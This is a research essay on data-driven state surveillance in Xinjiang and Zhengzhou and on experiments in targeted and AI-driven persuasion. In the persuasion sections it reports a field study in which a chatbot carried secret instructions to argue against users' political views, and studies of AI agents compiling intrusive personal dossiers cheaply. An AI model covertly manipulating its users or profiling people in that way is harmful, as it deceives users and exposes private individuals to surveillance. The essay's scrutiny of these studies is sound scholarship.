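After deadly riots in 2009, Xinjiang's regional government set out to merge previously separate data from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources, engineers who worked for it told the Associated Press (Kang, 2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*). By the time of the app, the platform tracked the locations of phones, ID cards and vehicles. It also used data on electricity, gas stations and parcel deliveries, along with input from cameras, checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones over Wi-Fi.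 The Intercept (2021) reported that a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, also contained text messages, call logs, and shopping and banking records.

Officials collected the rest in person, often during home visits that families apparently could not refuse. The app had fields for height, blood type, religion, politics, car color and contacts abroad. The platform linked all this to each resident's national ID number.

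### What triggered a flag

The app listed 36 "person types" for officials to watch for. Some were defined by religion or politics, such as unofficial imams and people who had served sentences for the 2009 riots. Others covered people who used an abnormal amount of electricity, had moved house, had given up their smartphones or seldom used their front door. A link to someone abroad could also draw officials' attention.

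When the central system found a match, it sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, and in some cases searched their phone. The app listed 51 tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. The officer then filled in a form stating whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to consist of simple conditional rules, such as one to investigate the driver of a car if they are not its registered owner.

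According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the China Cables, leaked documents published in 2019, include four secret bulletins to police and party officials on the platform's daily use. The searches they describe used equally simple rules. One search found 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same ID card (Xinjiang Party Committee, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017)). Another found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas (*Bulletin No. 2* (2017)).

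The largest search began with 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app. Its stated targets were people who had used the app to spread violent extremist material. According to *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform picked out 40,557 users, about 2% of the total, who belonged to groups the authorities already distrusted and had "harmful tags." The bulletin lists only 32 people as having joined a terrorist organization. Local officials were told to check all 40,557 one by one and to put anyone they could not clear into "concentrated training."

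### One week in June 2017

The best-known figures about the platform cover June 19 to 25, 2017, in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. They come from *Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week:

| What happened next | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
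| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The usual summary, that police sent more than 15,000 people to camps and detained about 700, is therefore correct. Some of the bulletin's figures don't add up, but the discrepancies don't affect that conclusion. In the English translation, the flags by prefecture add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, and the breakdown for preventive surveillance doesn't match its total either.

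The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities considered almost everyone flagged worthy of detention or internment. They detained or interned 67% of those flagged. The newspaper's conclusion holds if the count includes the 5,508 people the authorities had not managed to detain, which brings the share to 90%.

The bulletin has no category for people whom officers investigated and cleared. Some of the missing 419 may have been cleared, and public officials could clear themselves through their employer with a written guarantee. For most people, though, the investigation seems to have been more a step toward detention than a test of whether the flag was right.

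### The government's account

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity," respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It denied large-scale human rights violations and pointed out that Western countries use such technology too. Officials described the camps as vocational training centers. A 2019 government paper claimed that nearly 13,000 terrorists had been arrested in Xinjiang since 2014.

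The 2009 riots killed hundreds of people, and bombs hit a train station and a market in Ürümqi in 2014. Most of the conduct listed in the app had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, but the Kuai Ya search counted Uyghur users specifically, and Kang reports that risk scores in Xinjiang often deducted points for being Uyghur. In the June figures, police sent 22 people to the camps for each one they criminally detained, which is hard to reconcile with an operation against crime.

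### How much of it was prediction

Matching a list of app users against a list of imams is a database search, and it becomes a prediction only when someone treats a match as a sign of future violence.

The risk scores came closer to forecasting. Kang's account draws on leaked emails and software from Landasoft, a Chinese company that supplied the platform. The software tagged people with labels such as "studied abroad," and administrators then questioned them, calculated a score and decided whom to detain. Many scores were out of 100, and people lost points for being Uyghur, being between 15 and 55 or growing a beard. The deductions for age and ethnicity could do little to distinguish one Uyghur adult from another. Such a score is a statistical model only if someone set the deductions by checking which traits had preceded violence, and there is no known evidence that anyone did.

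The central system may have done more than the app shows. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, said in 2016 that it was building a program to predict terrorism, and a year later it opened a research laboratory with the Xinjiang police. Human Rights Watch could not tell to what extent the platform used more advanced algorithms. The platform may have included a population-scale behavioral model, but none of the flags described above needed one.

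### Why weak prediction was enough

Even the best Dutch births model was wrong about 45% of the people it listed, and births are far more common than terrorist attacks. If 1,000 people in a region of 10 million were planning violence, a rule that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would list 100,490 people. Only 500 of them would be planning violence, so about 99.5% of the list would be wrong.

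Whether such a list is useful depends on how the authority weighs its mistakes. Let p be the chance that a person is dangerous, M the harm the authority sees in missing a dangerous person, and F the harm it sees in detaining an innocent one. It will detain anyone for whom

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Everyone on the list has a 0.5% chance of being a plotter. If the authority considers detaining an innocent person as bad as missing a plotter, it would detain only people whose chance is above 50%, which rules out everyone on the list. If it considers missing a plotter 1,000 times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and it would detain all 100,490. Such an authority might pay for a model that found the 500 plotters missing from the list, but it would have little reason to pay for one that flagged fewer innocent people.

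Xinjiang's authorities seem to have reasoned much like this. Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers, told Kang that they would rather "grab thousands of innocents" than miss one criminal. Six former officers and administrators also described arrest quotas. Under a quota, officials decide in advance how many people to detain and use the software only to help choose whom.

Coercion requires some accuracy about what people have done. If the police detained people at random, obeying would be no safer than disobeying, and fear would give nobody a reason to change their behavior. But finding out what people have done is much easier than predicting what they will do. A phone search can establish that someone has WhatsApp, even though having WhatsApp is almost no evidence of terrorism.

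Former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbors, partly because they did not know what the authorities had banned. This suggests that the campaign changed the behavior of people it never detained. How much the software contributed is less clear, since camps and constant police visits would have frightened people without it.

The platform also got basic facts wrong. *Bulletin No. 14* reports phones registered under false names and dead people whose documents were still in use. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk. Superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie."

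The police had no reason to remove names or add noise to the data, because either would have made the platform useless to them. Keeping the databases separate would have obstructed them more, because many of the platform's rules depend on comparing different agencies' records. But keeping them separate would have required a court or regulator that could refuse the police, and Human Rights Watch found that China's police ministry answers only to the Communist Party.

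### Zhengzhou: control without a model

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors began traveling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to recover their money or protest. At the time, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to use public transport and enter public places. A red code was meant for people with COVID-19 and their close contacts.

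Two city officials decided to turn the depositors' codes red and had three other people do it. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported that the city's investigators found 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had come to Henan and scanned a code there. The other 871 were outside the province, and some of them had only scanned Zhengzhou's code from home. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reported that, according to one depositor, the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red.

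The scheme needed a list of customers and access to the health code system. The officials did not have to predict which depositors would protest, because they treated all of them as a threat. The investigators did not explain how the officials obtained the banks' customer details.

The red codes kept some depositors away from the protests. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes people who scanned a code at the station exit and could not leave. Others did protest, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

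Unlike most people flagged in Xinjiang, the depositors could attract national attention. Codes turned green again after heavy media coverage, and the city dismissed one official, demoted another and gave three others lesser penalties. Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes (Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022)).

### Newer platforms

The bulletins and the app date from 2017, and much less is known about how the Xinjiang platform works today. In *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved toward a more dispersed system of forced labor. Surveillance continued to expand. In October 2024, a vocational school in Xinjiang ordered a $113,000 system with 15 face-recognition terminals to control its buildings and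 cafeteria. The system again follows a simple rule, sending an alert with a photo when a student breaks curfew. Kondi cautions against generalizing from her case studies.

A police dashboard from Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, suggests that similar methods have spread. A researcher known as NetAskari found a demonstration version unprotected online, filled with real data. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the dashboard combined records of train seats, shopping and fuel purchases with face scans from ski resorts. It also mapped who appeared on camera with whom, and could alert police when a tagged journalist entered their area. A ticket reveals a planned trip but gives little information about trips nobody has booked, so Zheng's claim that the authorities can "perfectly anticipate" a journalist's itinerary is too strong.

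NetAskari told Zheng that the police no longer need two or three cars to follow someone. If so, the main change may be that surveillance requires fewer officers.

### Officials, AI agents and the cost of following up

The Xinjiang platform created a great deal of work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, or one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, and Kang reports that they also recruited nearly 100,000 officers. Human Rights Watch questioned how long the authorities could sustain this. In Zhengzhou, five people were enough to change the health codes, but they relied on checks already set up at stations and public buildings during the pandemic.

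AI agents could now do some of the investigating. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., December 2026) presented an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work needed to compile one was 30 hours. The agent occasionally uncovered affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. Its methods included inferring people's time zones from the timestamps on their published code. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) put the cost of a comprehensive profile at less than $3.

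If each dossier took 30 hours, compiling them on the 24,412 people flagged in that June week would have kept about 18,300 investigators busy full-time for the week. At $3 per dossier, they would have cost about $73,000.

These savings would matter in Xinjiang only if agents worked as well on police files as on the open web. The files contain far more than the web does about a farmer who rarely goes online, but they also contain the false names and dead people's documents that confused the police. Paleka and colleagues tested public sources, so their results don't show how well agents would work on police files.

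Desk research would also have to be a large part of the total cost. If it made up 30% of the cost of following up a flag, an 18-fold saving would reduce the total by 28%, compared with 85% if it made up 90%. Agents cannot knock on doors, search a phone at a checkpoint or guard a camp. Kang reports that police in eastern China spent about $37,000 on stopping one family from petitioning the government over its land, and much of that effort involved physically seizing them.

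Better dossiers would change who ends up in a camp only if officials were willing to let people go because of them. Officials who had a quota to fill, or who detained everyone they could not clear, had little use for more accurate dossiers. Cheap agents might make more difference to a government that investigates only a few critics because it lacks the staff to investigate thousands. That government would also depend on fewer people who might resign or talk to reporters, as Abliz and other former Xinjiang officials did.

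## Facebook's voting message and later tests of targeted persuasion

Companies and campaigns that only send messages depend on people choosing to act, unlike the authorities in Xinjiang and Zhengzhou, who could confine people without persuading them. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook measured the effect of a voting message in a randomized experiment with 61 million users. Nearly all of them got the same message, so the experiment tested the effect of reaching many people more than the effect of knowing about each person. Later researchers tested whether information about people makes messages more persuasive.

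### The 2010 experiment

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided the American adults who opened Facebook on November 2, 2010 into three groups. About 60 million people got a "social message" at the top of their news feed. It encouraged them to vote and showed a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. A second group of 611,044 got the same message without the pictures, and 613,096 got no message.

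Clicking the button is weak evidence of voting, since people may want their friends to think they voted. The team therefore matched 6.3 million users to public voter records, which list who voted but not for whom. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the social message than among those who got no message. The message without pictures made no measurable difference, so the effect seems to have come from seeing friends' faces rather than from the reminder.

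### How a tiny effect adds up

An effect of 0.39 points is one extra voter for every 256 people who saw the message. To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the effect by the number of recipients they had matched, about 6.2 million. They then divided by 0.40, because their voter records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters:

0.0039 × 6,200,000 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000 extra votes

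The team also estimated that recipients' close friends cast about 280,000 extra votes. The combined total of 340,000 was 0.14% of the voting-age population. This total leaves out any effect on voters whose records the team could not match to a Facebook account.

Few organizations could detect an effect this small. At a turnout of about 74%, a campaign would need to show the message to about 200,000 people and withhold it from another 200,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points. A campaign that reached 10,000 people would gain 39 votes, too few for it to detect.

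Extra votes change an election only if they favor one side. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a platform showed an equally effective message to two million supporters of one party in a state and to no one else, that party would gain about 7,800 votes. The platform would need little more than a guess at which party each user preferred. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Facebook did this.

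### How firm the vote totals are

The direct estimate has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, or from 9,000 to 111,000 votes. The interval is wide for an experiment on 61 million people because only 1% of them got no message, and only about 63,000 of those would have been among the matched voters.

For each close friend who got the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. This indirect estimate is less certain, partly because friends resemble each other, so the researchers could not use the usual formulas for statistical error. They instead kept the friendship network fixed, randomly reassigned the messages in many simulations, and recalculated the effect each time. In 95% of the simulations, chance alone produced between about 204,000 fewer votes and 188,000 more. The estimate of 282,000 more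 votes lies outside that range, so friends probably influenced each other, but the number could easily be far off.

The estimated effect on friends' voting also depends on who counts as a close friend. Bond and colleagues used the 20% of friendships with the most interaction, a cutoff they call arbitrary. The effect was near zero for weaker ties and noticeable only in that top 20%. If they chose the cutoff after seeing this pattern, the estimate is probably too high.

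Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, report a second experiment from the 2012 presidential election:

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect per close friend who got the message | 0.22 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per person | About 10 | About 5 |
| Extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
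| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The direct total rose because Facebook had more users. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. After the researchers accounted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.24 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

The effect per close friend fell by more than half in 2012, even though the definition of closeness was stricter. Some of the drop comes from how the effect was measured, since the 2012 figures include people who never opened Facebook that day. Two experiments by largely the same team support the claim that the message spread between close friends, but neither gives a reliable figure for how many votes this produced.

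### Ads matched to personality

Facebook's message used pictures of a person's friends but no other information about that person. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) matched the wording and images of ads to people's personalities. They started with a database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and topics they had endorsed. Liking "Stargate," for example, was associated with introversion. Because advertisers could select people by a Like but not by personality, the researchers used a single Like as a proxy for each person's personality.

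In the largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, the team showed ads written for extraverts or introverts to women of both types. The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Ads that matched the viewer's personality type produced 151 purchases per million people reached, and mismatched ads produced 98. The often-quoted 50% gain comes from this difference, which is 0.005 percentage points. The gain was still worthwhile for the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

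A campaign for a crossword app reached 84,176 people with ads that either matched or mismatched their openness to new experiences. About 0.66% installed the app after a matched ad and 0.51% after a mismatched one. In a third campaign, for a puzzle game, the team wrote a calmer ad for an audience that was introverted on average. The calmer ad had an installation rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual ad.

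The main criticism concerns how Facebook delivers ads. An advertiser picks an audience, but Facebook's software then looks for the people in it who are most likely to respond to that ad. Braun and Schwartz (2021) explain that two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which they call "divergent delivery," so comparing the ads is no longer a randomized experiment.

Suppose the matched and mismatched ads for an app are equally persuasive. Half of the audience installs apps often and would install this one at a rate of 0.8%, while the other half would do so at 0.2%. If Facebook shows the matched ad to a group that is 75% frequent installers, 0.65% of that group will install the app. If it shows the mismatched ad to an even mix, 0.5% will. The matched ad then appears 1.3 times as effective, the ratio Matz and colleagues found for the crossword app.

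Their own figures give some reason for concern, because among people low in openness, the matched crossword ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. The researchers checked that their results held after accounting for age and, in this campaign, gender, but Facebook's software uses much more than that to choose who sees an ad. Matching may still have worked, but these campaigns cannot separate the effect of better wording from the effect of better delivery.

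An experiment in which researchers controlled which ads Facebook users saw suggests that targeting does have an effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had selected for somebody else, and clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations. This is sound evidence that Facebook's targeting finds ads people are more interested in, but it mostly concerns matching products to people, and clicking on an ad doesn't show that a person's opinion has changed.

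### Political microtargeting

Unlike a company with many products to advertise, a political campaign usually wants everyone to support the same candidate or policy, so targeting can change only the argument or who receives it.

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues tested whether political ads are more persuasive when matched to the viewer. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 survey participants watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or got only basic information. The team trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. More than 5,000 new participants then saw an ad the model had picked for them, the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad, or no ad.

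In the main test, the targeted ads were 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the best single ad moved opinion by 3 points, targeted ads would move it by about 5. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another test that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Targeting by up to four traits worked no better than targeting by one, such as party. A campaign with a list of party members might therefore get most of the benefit without detailed profiles.

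That result may not hold for consumer choices. In an experiment on energy-efficient light bulbs, *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* found that messages targeted on twenty traits improved choices more than messages targeted on ten.

Real campaigns have produced smaller effects than those measured in surveys. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020 that involved two million voters. It had no detectable effect on average turnout because changes in two groups nearly canceled out. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a model had scored as leaning toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those scored as leaning toward Trump. If each group had contained a million voters and all had seen the ads, Biden would have gained a net 7,000 votes from turnout, at about $1,300 per vote.

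Claims about ads meant to keep people from voting are harder to assess. Young Mie Kim's team at the University of Wisconsin had more than 10,000 people install an app that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Those who saw voter suppression ads on Facebook were 1.9 percent less likely to vote, according to the university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin. But nobody assigned the ads at random, and PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* reports that the senders concentrated on non-White voters in battleground states. The researchers adjusted for differences between people who did and did not see the ads, but the senders may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote for reasons the data did not capture.

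### Personalized arguments from language models

Tappin's team could only choose among existing ads, but a language model can write a new argument for each person. That ability revived the fear that personal data would make persuasion much stronger.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates with a human who lacked it. It was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two sides were not equally persuasive.

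The 81.2% combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person with the effect of personalizing. Even without personal data, GPT-4 did somewhat better than people, though the difference was not statistically significant. People often misread the 81.2% as the benefit of personal data alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites it as a comparison with a persuader that had no such data.

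Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, isolated the effect of the data. They had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 participants. Some messages used up to nine facts that the participant had reported, some used facts that were wrong for that participant, and some used none. The effects on support for a policy, in percentage points, were:

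| Issue | Correct facts | Wrong facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The generic messages did at least as well as the personalized ones, and significantly better on two issues. Given the reported significance level, the true average effect of personalizing probably lies between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.9. Adding more facts made no clear difference either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument may be much the same for everyone, or that GPT-4's messages relied on crude stereotypes of what, say, a young Democrat believes.

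*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points and that customizing the messages did not make them more persuasive.

The largest test put a narrower range on the gain. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used nine demographic and political facts. The team compared this with other ways to make a model more persuasive:

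| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

When simply told to be persuasive, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, so withholding all personal data would have removed only about a twentieth of the effect. The gain from choosing among candidate replies applies to openly available models. For the leading commercial models it was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

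The reply-picking method can work without data about the person it is persuading. The team trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Like the inference about the smoker, the method applies a pattern learned from other people, so withholding personal details gives little protection against it.

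The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to use evidence led it to make more claims, and more of those claims were false.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Salvi's team compared a machine that personalized its arguments with a person, and Matz and colleagues mostly compared matched ads with mismatched ones. The second comparison can make targeting look more effective than it is. In the NATO results in the table above, a generic message beat both kinds of targeted message, even though messages based on correct facts about the recipient beat those based on wrong facts by 4.7 points.

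The studies also measured different outcomes. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small advantage for political ads matched to personality, but they asked people how persuasive an ad seemed, not whether it had changed their minds. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* relied partly on similar ratings, as well as on how much people said they would pay for an iPhone. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more after seeing an ad written for extraverts. Because an ad can suit someone's taste without changing their opinion, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes.

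Salvi's team divided 900 people among 12 conditions, or about 75 each, which is too few to measure a gain of half a point. The large experiments are better evidence for arguments about political issues, and in them personal data added less than one point. Their results apply less to advertising, where most of the task is knowing what someone wants to buy.

### What data the targeting used

| Study | Information used to choose or write the message |
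|---|---|
| Bond and colleagues; Jones and colleagues | Facebook friendships |
| Matz and colleagues | One Facebook Like per person |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Whatever Facebook normally uses to target ads |
| Tappin and colleagues | One to four traits from a survey |
| Aggarwal et al. | Predicted support for Trump |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six traits from a survey |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine traits from a survey |
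| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions, reasons and nine traits from a survey |

None of these teams tailored messages with payment histories, phone locations or tax and health registers. The Facebook teams used voter records, which are administrative records, but only to measure turnout. Facebook's commercial targeting may draw on purchases that advertisers report to it.

No one has tested whether richer behavioral records would help, but the large 2025 study gives a reason for doubt. Its models were given each participant's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, which a bank could only guess at from payments, but this added less than half a point. Payment or location records might be more useful for deciding whom to contact and when. Revolut's test on abandoned credit applications suggests that they may also help match messages to customers.

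Companies can also learn what works more easily than political campaigns can. David Rand, a co-author of Tappin's study, told MIT News that Facebook can find out whether someone bought a product and improve its targeting accordingly. A campaign rarely finds out how a person voted, because the ballot is secret.

### From attitudes to action

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which people can change on a questionnaire without consequence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after chatting with a chatbot for about seven minutes. Compared with people who chatted about something neutral, those whose chatbot argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more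 likely in another.

Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also raised signing by 16.2 points, but this was the smallest increase among the eight approaches. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did.

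A party that wants people to act may therefore gain more from knowing who already agrees with it than from knowing how to phrase an argument. Behavioral records could help it predict who agrees.

In another 2026 experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers to raise money for charity. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

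The researchers had paid these people to have the conversation, but Facebook's message had to persuade people at a glance while they were doing something else. Voting also takes more effort than signing or donating, which take a minute. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 0.39 and 19.7 points.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views when they were not required to discuss politics. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever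 the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The team chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should be easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and even randomly chosen ads had moved opinion on it in Tappin's experiment.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

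The main obstacle was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had encountered it. The team then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never saw an argument.

Lack of exposure only partly explained the smaller effect. Among people who got the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that mentioned a basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

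The chatbot was familiar to its users and had more personal information about them than most of the survey experiments provided. Users of other AI services had supplied a document in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. Velez and colleagues did not test how much the familiarity and personal information contributed, but covert persuasion was not powerful even with both.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the service was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder might therefore lose customers, and outsiders could catch it by comparing the chatbot's answers over time. But the instructions were deliberately mild, and the team did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more. Even an effect of 1 percentage point would change 100,000 votes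 if ten million voters used the chatbot.

### Fading effects and competing messages

Opinions partly drift back in the weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. The users' views of social media became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original.

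A campaign can get around this by asking for action at once, as Facebook did on Election Day. But people also hear the most from everyone else then. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the chatbot experiment, and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Jones and colleagues note that American campaign spending rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to $7 billion in 2012, which may be one reason Facebook's message seemed to work less well the second time.

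Survey experiments on AI persuasion mostly leave out this competition. A participant hears one side from a persuasive chatbot for seven or nine minutes, then answers questions before anyone can argue the other side. If both sides in an election had equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same voters, much of the effect would probably cancel out. The advantage would then go to whichever side could reach voters the other could not, and a company that owns a widely used platform can do that more easily than a campaign that has to buy ads on it.

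## Language models that simulate how a public will respond

To learn whether a message works, a campaign has to test it on people, and detecting an effect as small as that of Facebook's voting message takes hundreds of thousands of them. Language models offer a cheaper first step. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, adds a message, and asks how she would answer a question. The researcher repeats this for many other descriptions, with and without the message, and the difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect. Developers can also tune a model on records of people's choices in experiments to make its answers more like theirs.

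A campaign could run a thousand drafts through such a simulation and test only the best few on voters. The chatbots that ranked a dozen possible replies by predicted persuasiveness already did something similar. Governments could also test policies this way. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults with different skills to judge Canada's national AI strategy. The method needs no records about the people who will get the message.

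### Forecasting which messages work

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's forecasts of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, added that the forecasts systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

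Someone choosing between messages needs to know which works best more than how large each effect is. Suppose a campaign has ten drafts whose true effects are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten would typically have an effect of about 4.5 points. Picking the draft with the highest forecast would yield about 3 + 1.54 × r points, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects. That is 4.3 points if r is 0.85 and 3.5 if r is 0.3.

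The 0.85 correlation is probably too high for this purpose because it covers experiments on many subjects. Ranking ten drafts about the same policy is harder than telling which of two experiments will have the larger effect. The *Nature* version also covers 15 megastudies, large experiments that usually compare many ways of changing the same outcome. Correlations were lower for these, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A campaign might therefore get something like an expert panel's judgment for the cost of some computing.

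*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a system for forecasting the results of field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary life. The system correctly predicted the results of 78% of 276 experiments from the economics literature but did worse on complex social issues. This is encouraging for forecasting behavior, but the model may have encountered some of the published results in training.

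### Simulating particular people

A model can forecast an average effect accurately without predicting any individual correctly. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) also tested individual predictions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The team then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person.

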